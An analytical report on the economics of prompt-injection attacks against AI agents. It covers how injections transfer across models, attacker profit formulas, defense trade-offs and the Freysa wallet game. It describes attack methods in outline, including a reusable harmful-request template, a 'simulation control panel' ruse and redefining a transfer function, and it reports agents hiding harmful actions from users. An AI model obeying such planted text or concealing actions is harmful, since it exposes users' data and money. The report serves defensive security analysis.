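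The formula assumes that the defender doesn't improve. But OpenAI's own searches get cheaper at the same rate, and a better model improves its automated attacker as well as everyone else's. Whether this keeps the company ahead depends partly on how many distinct weaknesses remain. If there are few, a developer with a large budget may find most of them before anyone else does. Cheaper searches help outsiders more if there are very many, because an outsider only has to find one weakness while the developer has to find nearly all of them.

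Some of the attacker's costs also don't depend on the price of computing. To test an injection on a commercial agent, he has to pay the company's price and use an account it can close. His labor costs fall only if language models take over more of the preparation that Nasr and colleagues did by hand. If labor makes up most of *F*, as it probably does for the cheapest searches, even free computing would lower his total cost only slightly.

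### Laboratory access and a real attacker's costs

Laboratory conditions make the search easier. Chen and colleagues let the attacker know the user's request and the other text that the agent reads, and acknowledge that this favors him. In the tests of PIPETTE, the attacker saw every action the agent took. Someone who plants an injection on a public web page does not know what the visiting agents' users have asked for. To find wording that works for ten different requests, he has to test each promising candidate ten times, and fewer candidates will pass. He may also have to build a realistic copy of the agent, with its tools and filters, and a company that notices his tests may close his account or train its model to resist the injections he tried.

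In other respects, the laboratory figures are too high. Researchers set the attacker's task in advance, run the search once and usually pay full price for computing. A criminal can choose the easiest profitable task, run several searches and perhaps use stolen accounts. He may not need to search at all if someone else publishes the results. Chen and colleagues have released the injections from their search so that other developers can train on them without paying to generate their own, but attackers can read them too.

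The two kinds of error affect different attackers. An attacker running a mass campaign needs an injection that works across many unknown requests, so $35 is probably too low an estimate of his cost. An attacker who wants one executive's mailbox can learn which assistant the executive uses and guess at routine requests, such as a summary of the morning's email, so his conditions are closer to the laboratory's. Even at $1,300, the search would cost him far less than the $10,000 he could rationally spend on a single try.

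## Experiments on reusing one injection against many deployments of the same model

Most of these searches looked for an injection that works on one task with one model. A mass attacker would rather have text that works in many deployments, because he then has to run the search only once. Thousands of products run on a small number of models, so he could in principle use the result of a single search against all of them.

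Transfer is the success of an injection found on one model or deployment when someone uses it on another. There are four kinds:

- Transfer across tasks means that the injection still works when the agent is doing a different job for its user.
- Transfer across products means that it works on another company's agent, which runs on the same model but has different standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters.
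- Transfer across versions means that it works on a newer release of the model, or on a smaller or larger sibling.
- Transfer across developers means that it works on another company's model.

An attacker who plants text on a public web page needs at least transfer across tasks.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs contests in which outsiders attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, which allowed both direct and indirect injection. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules.

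The researchers then tried the winning attacks on other models. In his talk about the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that 15 to 50 percent of them transferred. The researchers also ran 4,700 selected winning attacks on 19 models. With one attack per deployment, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of deployments. With ten attacks per deployment, most models broke their rules in nearly every deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini failed too, although nobody had attacked them in the contest. An attacker who can plant several old injections is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who can plant only one.

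*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later contest that covered only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

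Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by rerunning up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on each of 15 models. Only 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but 53 percent worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

### From robust models to weaker ones

The attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models, but only 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

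*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with six models on copies of popular websites. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1 percent.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a well-trained model, so it works more widely. That may be right, but some of the asymmetry arises because a model that resists most injections will also resist most of those that work on other models. Korgul and colleagues tested the same 630 combinations of task and injection on every model. About 80 worked on GPT-5 and about 270 on DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, no more than 30 percent of the 270 could have worked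 on GPT-5.

The most robust model may not be the best place for an attacker to start. In the contest, people needed about 200 attempts per success on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who only wants to reach users of weaker models may be able to use an injection found in fewer attempts on one of those models. The transfer rates of 44 to 81 percent come from only 44 attacks, and they may be inflated because contestants could adapt what had worked on one model to others.

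### Reuse across tasks and products

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes searches for wording that an attacker could wrap around any goal. Each search scored candidates on 18 training tasks at once and took about 2.4 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for a search on a single task. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a search costs $4.80 instead of $1.20, excluding fees for the commercial models that wrote and graded the injections.

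The reusable wording worked 45.2 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, about as often as wording made for each task. It did almost as well on travel-booking tasks, which the search had not included. Against GPT-5 it worked only 4.7 percent of the time overall, and never on the travel tasks. A cheap search can find widely reusable text for a weak model, but the text found for GPT-5 seemed to work only on the kinds of task it was made for.

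An injection can transfer better when it is tied to one kind of job. *SkillJect* (2026) poisoned "skills", packages of instructions an agent loads for a particular type of work. It used one request to create each poisoned skill and 20 other requests for the same skill to test it. The injections still worked 70 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the type of attack.

The best evidence on transfer across products comes from the competitions, because each simulated deployment had its own instructions and tools. Zou and colleagues describe a template into which an attacker can insert any harmful request. It worked in 58, 50 and 45 percent of the deployments on three Gemini models, and in 33 percent on two models from other developers. In the later contest, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they succeeded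 in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

That participant could see the target conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. An attacker without that knowledge has to write a more general injection, which can succeed less often. Korgul and colleagues found that small references to the user's task, such as "the event details" instead of "the content", raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also found that agents completed fewer of their users' own tasks when its attack strings had to work across different tasks and goals, which makes users more likely to notice that something is wrong.

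Permissions can stop an injection even after the model has followed it. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks that people competing for prizes had typed into a simulated bank's payment agent. His employer developed the safeguard he tested, which is code that compares each payment with a list of approved recipients and limits. The 14 models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the safeguard and none in 69,297 runs with it.

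The attacks in this collection also rarely worked across models. Of 2,809, only 73 produced a forbidden transfer on any model, and only one did so on five. But the collection included many attacks that had never worked, whereas Gray Swan reran only attacks that had already succeeded. These were also direct attacks, so the result is better evidence about permissions than about planted text.

Neither Gray Swan's contest nor Uchibeke's test measured how much a product's filters reduce transfer. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch off their filters, so the reported transfer rates are probably higher than they would be for products that use filters.

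### Reuse across versions and developers

Hofer and colleagues also tested a different kind of injection, which surrounds the attacker's request with strings of odd-looking text. They computed these strings from the internals of Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models, using only tasks on which the strings had worked at least once.

| Model | Success rate of strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|
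| Qwen3-4B (where the search took place) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each |

Larger models in the same family had less of this weakness, and most other developers' models had almost none. Attacks that imitate a model's internal message format can be even more model-specific. In *ChatInject* (2025), GLM-4.5 followed 57 percent of injections in its own format and at most 0.3 percent in any other. But Kimi-K2 followed 54 percent in the format of Qwen-3, which comes from a different company. Judging by the competitions, persuasion in ordinary language seems to transfer between developers' models more easily than either of these technical tricks. The live injection that Zscaler tested on 26 models used such persuasion, though only four made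 the payment.

An attacker trained against one model can do much worse against another, even in the same family. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra until it succeeded 45.0 percent of the time within ten attempts. Without further training, it succeeded 7.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is more robust than Terra in any case. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0 percent for Sol, 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna, a third model in the family.

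A 7.3 percent success rate is poor for an attack but may be a useful starting point for a new search. An earlier attacker model started training on Terra at only 6.1 percent. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training on Sol, so it is unclear what rate it would have reached.

An attacker can also reuse the idea behind an injection after its wording stops working. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 16 cooperating attacker agents a file of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the file raised the share of scenarios the agents broke within 150 tries from 9 to 27 percent. The file made almost no difference when the stronger Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker. But when Argon started with an empty file and added each successful strategy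 as it went, its share rose from 65 to 95 percent.

### Software monoculture and the central patch

Security specialists had a similar argument about Microsoft two decades earlier. In September 2003, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. If almost every computer runs the same operating system, a flaw in one is a flaw in nearly all of them, and a single attack could disrupt a country's critical infrastructure. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes their conclusion that the goal "must be to break the monoculture". The term monoculture comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole field of the same crop.

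Schechter and Smith make the economic version of the argument, that thieves can reuse one flaw against everyone who runs the same software. This applies to agents at least as well as it did to Windows.

A company that leaves a robust model for an obscure, weaker one could easily become more vulnerable to old injections. Only 2.5 percent of the reused attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which many contestants had tried to break, while around half worked on several less robust models. Variety helps most when the alternatives are about equally robust and have different weaknesses.

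A developer can also vary the copies of a shared product. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (CIO Insight, 2006) reports that Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to better resist viruses and worms. Companies that build on the same model could similarly use different instructions and filters, but a template that works in half of all deployments suggests that different instructions alone are not enough.

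The main reply to the monoculture argument is that a developer can repair a shared model once for everyone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or add a filter, and every product that uses the updated model benefits immediately, whereas a Windows patch in 2003 protected only the computers whose owners installed it. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, a central repair would be a very high patching rate. The repair does not reach products that stay on an older version or copies of open models that people run on their own machines.

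New model versions seem to stop many old injections. One collection of attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that less than 1 percent of reused attacks from Gray Swan's contest now work on the latest Gemini models and some Claude models. However, Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models, so part of the improvement may come from training on these or very similar attacks.

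Attackers can still find new injections by searching again. With up to 320 tries per scenario, Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker found a working injection in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99 against each of three open models. The rates for real thefts might be lower, because the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and the researchers had switched off Google's external defenses on the Gemini models. A patch evidently doesn't prevent the next injection, but it forces the attacker to repeat the search.

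### Spreading a $10,000 search

Suppose that a search costs $10,000 and produces an injection that earns the attacker an average of $2 a day from each deployment where it works, after the cost of exposures. His profit is:

profit = *m* × *t* × $2 × *D* − $10,000

Here *m* is the number of deployments he reaches, *t* is the share in which the injection works, and *D* is the number of days before a patch stops it. If it works in all of them, the results are:

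| Deployments | Search cost per deployment | Profit after 100 days | Profit if a patch arrives after 10 days | Days needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | −$9,800 | −$9,980 | 5,000 |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | −$8,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $1,990,000 | $190,000 | half a day |

The patch makes the attack on 100 deployments unprofitable, but the attack on 10,000 recovers its cost long before the patch arrives. Imperfect transfer reduces the profit, but the attacker still makes $50,000 in ten days if the injection works in only 30 percent of the 10,000 deployments.

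A slow start reduces the attacker's profit more. If he reaches 100 new deployments each day instead of all 10,000 at once, he takes in $11,000 before the patch, for a profit of only $1,000. An attacker may start this slowly if he has to wait for a search engine to index his page or for developers to install his package.

In every row, the attacker breaks even after 5,000 deployment-days, which could be one deployment for 5,000 days or 10,000 deployments for half a day. Detection can cap that total, as it does for Schechter and Smith's serial thief. Suppose each deployment-day has a 1 in 2,000 chance of alerting the developer, who patches the model at once. The attacker can then expect about 2,000 deployment-days, worth $4,000, however many deployments he reaches. He therefore expects to lose money even if he spreads the search cost over more deployments.

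That result depends on an immediate patch. With 10,000 deployments, the attacker earns another $20,000, twice the cost of the search, for each day between the alert and the patch. Retraining a model usually takes longer than a day, so a filter deployed quickly may reduce this attacker's profit more than a better model released a month later.

This does little to deter an attacker who wants one executive's mailbox, because the injection doesn't have to work anywhere else or keep working until the next day.

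## Measured defenses and whether they make attacks unprofitable

A patch limits how long an injection can earn money. Other defenses act on other terms of the profit formula:

| Defense | Effect on the formula | In the example of the $3 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model, filtering what it reads | Lower success rate *p* | Fewer agents obey the sentence about the fee |
| Removing tools or access | Lower *q*, the share of agents worth hijacking | Fewer agents can pay anyone |
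| Spending caps, refund limits, confirmations | Lower average take *v* | The agent can pay a stranger 30 cents at most |
| Monitoring what agents do | Higher chance of detection | Someone notices hundreds of payments to one new account |
| Patching | Fewer exposures *N* before the injection stops working | The attacker has ten days instead of a hundred |

Some defenses belong in more than one row. Training also raises the fixed cost *F*, because the attacker has to search longer for an injection that works, and a filter that catches an injection may alert the developer to the campaign. Large companies combine several kinds of defense. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses both standing instructions that set outside text apart and a detector that feeds into its security monitoring.

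The success rate and the amount stolen per successful attack appear in the formula only as a product, so a tenfold cut in either reduces a thief's profit equally. With 100,000 exposures to the $3 fee, cutting the success rate from 10 to 1 percent turns a $150 profit into a $120 loss, and so does capping spending at 30 cents.

The lower success rate is better for the attacker's victims, because 10 owners have to clean up after a hijacked agent, rather than 100 with the spending cap.

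If an attacker wants to cause damage, the two cuts differ even in their effect on him. If he wants agents to delete their owners' files, a spending cap does not take away anything he values. Cutting *p* tenfold spares nine victims in ten, but he has no reason to stop if exposures are free. To reduce his *v*, the defender has to limit deletion itself, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

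Limits on access also work better than a lower *p* against an attacker targeting one victim, because repeated attempts can't open a folder that the agent has no permission to open. A cap on each payment is weaker, because the attacker can request many payments unless the total is also capped.

### Current success rates

Developers publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. Many include results from Gray Swan's benchmark, which reruns attacks from the company's public contests on new models.

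| Model | Attacks | Tries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Generated by OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark (not adapted to the model) | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
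| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attacker | Up to 320 | 34% |

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of the company's own attacker, GPT-Red, falls from 3.77 to 0.21 percent of queries, an 18-fold cut. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic reported 20.0 percent for Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, presumably with a different set of attacks, so small differences between system cards mean little.

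Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its injection tests. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Schneier on Security quotes an attack success rate for Opus 5 of 0.2 percent on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, down from 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2 percent.

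iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's models did best on Gray Swan's new tracker. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. A small share of agents running on a model this weak can keep mass attacks profitable. If 5 percent of agents ran on Nemotron and all the others were immune, an attacker who planted 15 injections would still succeed against nearly 5 percent of agents.

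The attacker's freedom to adapt can matter more than the choice of model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts against the same model, about 14 times as often. Part of this gap may come from the different tasks. Safeguards around the model cut the 7.03 percent to 2.09 percent. Anthropic found a similar benefit from improved safeguards in earlier tests of its browser extension. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0 percent of attacks on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with the improved ones.

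Cheaper models are catching up with expensive ones at resisting prompt injection in some settings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly on tasks where the agent uses a graphical interface.

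### What these rates cost an attacker

Suppose every agent reading the page with the $3 fee resists injection as well as Opus 5 did on a single attempt, so *p* is 0.2 percent. With 1 percent of agents worth hijacking, each exposure earns the attacker 0.006 cents on average. He needs 2.5 million exposures to recover his $150, compared with 50,000 at a 10 percent success rate. If each exposure costs him a hundredth of a cent, the campaign loses money at any scale. If he can get only 100,000 exposures, he takes in $6.

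The break-even reach depends heavily on which test *p* comes from. For Opus 4.8, it is 1 million exposures based on Gray Swan's reused attacks, but about 71,000 based on the adaptive coding attack, or 239,000 with safeguards. An attacker who posts text on a public page cannot adapt it to each visitor as the test attacker could, so his true figure is probably between these extremes. He may also have to pay more than $150 to find an injection that works on such a resistant model.

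An attacker who wants one executive's mailbox would need an average of 500 tries at a *p* of 0.2 percent, if the tries are independent. If the mailbox is worth $1 million to him, each try is worth up to $2,000, and sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. Without detection, the defense with the most robust result in the table would delay this attacker but not deter him.

If each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance that someone detects the attacker and shuts him out for good, his chance of ever succeeding falls to about 4 percent. That chance is still worth almost $40,000 to him on average, but the executive now has a 96 percent chance of keeping the mailbox private.

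The attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark were not fully independent. If each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, 15 attempts would have produced at least one success about 3 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0 percent. Some scenarios are evidently harder to break than others, so an attacker who can choose among victims will need fewer attempts than one who cannot.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

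In March 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should assume some manipulation will succeed and limit the harm it can do. It gave the example of an email about a company restructuring that worked half the time in testing. At that rate, an attacker needs to send two emails on average to succeed. A defense that cut the success rate tenfold would raise that average to only 20.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee or threaten them, and the employee will sometimes give in. The employer therefore doesn't rely on the employee's judgment alone, but also limits how much they can refund and uses software that flags likely phishing emails.

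A refund limit per customer does little to stop an attacker who can open new accounts cheaply. Suppose an agent can refund each customer up to $50, and half of all fraudulent requests succeed. If a new account costs ten cents, the attacker earns an average of about $25 per account and can keep opening more. A daily limit on all refunds to new accounts would cap his total, although honest new customers might then have to wait.

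To counter information theft, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a stranger's email is a source, and opening a web address is a sink because the address can carry stolen data. A safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If it detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

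OpenAI's post gives no catch rate for Safe Url, but if it caught 90 percent of the thefts that the restructuring email triggered, the email would succeed 5 percent of the time instead of 50. Multiplying the failure rates of the two defenses is valid only if they fail independently, and an attacker who knows about Safe Url can look for a route it doesn't check.

Permission limits can leave such routes open. SuperAlign describes an attack in which researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in an apparently harmless file. Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files, then sent private data out through a programming interface. The sandbox restricts what the agent can connect to, but it allowed this connection because the destination was on its approved list. Such a list protects data only if an attacker cannot collect the data from any destination on it.

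OpenAI's system card also measures the effect of confirmations, but on the agent's own mistakes. The test tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and the card does not describe them as injection attacks. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For Astra, they fell only from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, and its rate of data leaks hardly changed. Because this policy consists of instructions to the model, an injection might cause the model not to ask. Payment software that blocks any transaction the user hasn't approved doesn't have that weakness.

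### What defenses cost in fidelity

Defenses also have drawbacks when no attacker is present. A contract may contain instructions, and software documentation is full of commands. A model trained to treat such text as suspicious may omit it without telling the user.

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,168 translation, editing, extraction and counting tasks, each with a harmless instruction or question embedded in the document. In one task, the user asks for a list of the universities in a text. The text mentions some in Illinois and Iowa, and also contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers the question says "California", while one that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list. A model that ignores the question leaves Stanford out, which a test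 that measured only attack success would count as a good result.

The researchers define security as the share of cases in which the model does not obey the embedded text, and fidelity as the share in which it preserves the content the task needs. They tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defenses, and none scored high on both measures. These are some of the results:

| Model and defense | Security | Fidelity |
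|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defense | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign (extra training) | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens (special tokens in the input) | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no added defense | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added defense | 85.2% | 67.7% |

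SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure on the smaller Llama model, but they achieve this differently. The undefended model obeyed 574 embedded texts. With SecAlign, it treated 54 percent of them as data and ignored 37 percent, compared with 27 percent treated as data and 60 percent ignored with DefensiveTokens.

These security scores are not comparable with the success rates in system cards, because a model that answers a harmless question about Stanford might still refuse to send money. The fidelity scores also come from documents that contain instruction-like text, and many documents contain none.

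For a developer, the trade-off depends on how common injections are. On the larger Llama model, SecAlign stopped the model from obeying injections in about 52 more cases per hundred, but lost legitimate content in about 26 more. Suppose that these benchmark rates hold in practice, that legitimate instruction-like passages are 1,000 times as common as injections, and that each hijacking costs the user $300. SecAlign would then be worthwhile only if losing a legitimate passage cost the user less than about 60 cents. That might be true for a shopping agent that reads reviews, but probably not for an agent that translates contracts.

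The trade-off may not be permanent. Hermon and colleagues took a model already defended with SecAlign and trained it to prefer treating embedded text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. Fidelity on editing tasks, which they had kept out of this training, rose from 46.5 to 83.2 percent, while security stayed above 99 percent. The experiment did not include an attacker who adapted to the new training.

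### Whether 99 percent is a failing grade

Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, thinks a high success rate is the wrong goal for defenders. Some products claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, but he wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He has since said the same of 99 percent.

Willison is most concerned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. His example is an email asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. One success could give the attacker every account that uses that mailbox, and the attacker can word the request in endless ways. He would therefore treat any model that has read an attacker's text as if the attacker controlled everything it does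 next.

For this reason, he favors designs that prevent such text from triggering any consequential action. In one such design, the agent plans its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send the day's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one person. A malicious calendar entry can still corrupt the message, but the design guarantees that it cannot change the recipient. The drawback is that the agent can no longer change its plan when it reads something useful.

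David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre shares this technical diagnosis. He advises organizations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of injection, because it may never be fully mitigated. He also prefers limits enforced by ordinary code over filters, so the two men largely agree on what to build. They differ on how much credit to give a defense that makes injection less likely but still possible.

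Much of that difference depends on the attacker. Willison's argument applies to an attacker who can make hundreds of unnoticed attempts on one valuable mailbox. David C's advice also makes sense for an organization whose attackers are mostly opportunists. With the $3 fee, an attacker must reach five times as many targets to break even if the defense stops 99.8 percent of injections instead of 99 percent. A grade that treats those two rates as the same leaves out most of the defense's effect on fraud.

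Willison's case gets stronger as tailored attacks get cheaper, because repeated attempts become worthwhile against more people. If developers detect failures quickly, the attacker cannot keep trying, which strengthens David C's case.

### When an imperfect defense is enough

Costs can justify an imperfect defense if these conditions hold:

- The likely attackers want money, and their expected take per exposure is less than an exposure costs them, or something keeps the campaign below its break-even reach.
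- The user or company can absorb the worst that one hijacked agent could do, since some attackers are not looking for a profit.
- Failed attempts cost the attacker something he cannot cheaply replace, such as access to the victim.
- The attack would still lose money if searches became several times cheaper or more agents gained the ability to pay.

An agent that can spend $20 a month at approved shops might meet all four conditions, but one with full access to an executive's mailbox fails the second, even if it rarely follows an injection. The second condition also limits how far a developer can rely on training, because lowering *p* makes the worst case rarer but no less severe.

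A published success rate covers only one term of the first condition, and that term varies so much between coding and screen use, even for a single model, that an average would misrepresent both. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have covered very few scenarios.

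A single-attempt success rate is also a poor guide to how often repeated attempts will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate within a hundred would have been 99 percent. Some targets therefore withstood attacks far better than the average suggests, and others must have been far weaker.

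Short test tasks may miss further weaknesses. PromptArmor, which sells security services, built its benchmark from long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

Finally, an average success rate counts a leaked lunch invitation the same as a leaked password. A company that wants to give an agent access to its bank account needs to know how often an adaptive attacker gets a payment through after hundreds of attempts, how large that payment can be, and how many attempts the attacker can make before someone notices.

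## Challenges in which people paid or competed to hack an agent

A public game in November 2024 provided most of these numbers for one agent that could lose real money. The agent, Freysa, was a chatbot that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the first person to persuade it to release the money won the contents of the wallet.

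The game resembles a natural experiment, in which ordinary events vary the thing a researcher wants to study. Everyone could see the fee for an attempt and the prize, but not the success rate. As with the executive's mailbox, another attempt makes money on average only if its chance of success is greater than the fee divided by the prize. Anyone who pays must therefore either expect a success rate above that threshold or want something besides the prize.

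### The first Freysa game

The first message to Freysa cost $10, and the price rose 0.78 percent with each message, up to $4,500. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 70 percent of every fee went into the prize. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* says the prize started at $3,000. Players could read the agent's instructions and source code. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, considers this a strength of the game because he distrusts challenges that hide the prompt.

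Players posed as security auditors and made emotional or philosophical appeals. The winning message instead redefined the agent's tools. Freysa could call one function to approve a transfer and another to reject it. A player called p0pular.eth claimed to be starting a new session, said the approval function was for incoming money, and offered to donate $100. Freysa called the function and transferred its whole balance. By then 195 players had sent 482 messages. The fee for the last message was $449.22 and the prize was $47,316.05, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, although Willison puts the fee at $444.36.

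| Message | Fee | Prize | Success rate at which a try breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,000 | 0.53% |
| 200 | $47 | $6,300 | 0.74% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,300 | 0.91% |
| 400 | $222 | $22,000 | 1.01% |
| 482 | $449 | $47,300 | 0.95% |

The first and last rows use reported figures, and the others follow from the published rules. Under the rules alone, the last fee would be about $420 and the prize about $39,800. Players paid in ether, so a rise in its dollar price during the game may explain part of the difference from the reported figures.

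One success in 482 is 0.21 percent, which is below every threshold in the table. But a single success leaves the true rate uncertain. If every message had the same chance of succeeding, any rate between about 0.005 and 0.77 percent would fit the result reasonably well. The cheapest messages may have been worth their price, but an average message probably wasn't worth the price charged at the end. Later messages may have been better than average, though, because their writers could learn from earlier failures.

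Freysa's fee rose 45-fold over the game, but the success rate players needed to break even rose less than threefold, because fees from failed attempts funded most of the prize. Under these rules, that rate can never exceed 0.78/70, or about 1.1 percent. If the prize had stayed at $3,000, the last player would have needed a 15 percent chance of winning. The same escalating fee would deter a thief attacking a company's agent much sooner, because other thieves' failures do not add to what he can steal.

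### Why people paid

As a group, the players lost money. If the prize grew by 70 percent of their fees, they paid about $63,000 to win $47,300. According to answers that the developers passed to The Block, players got back 15 percent of the fees, but they still paid about $54,000 after that refund.

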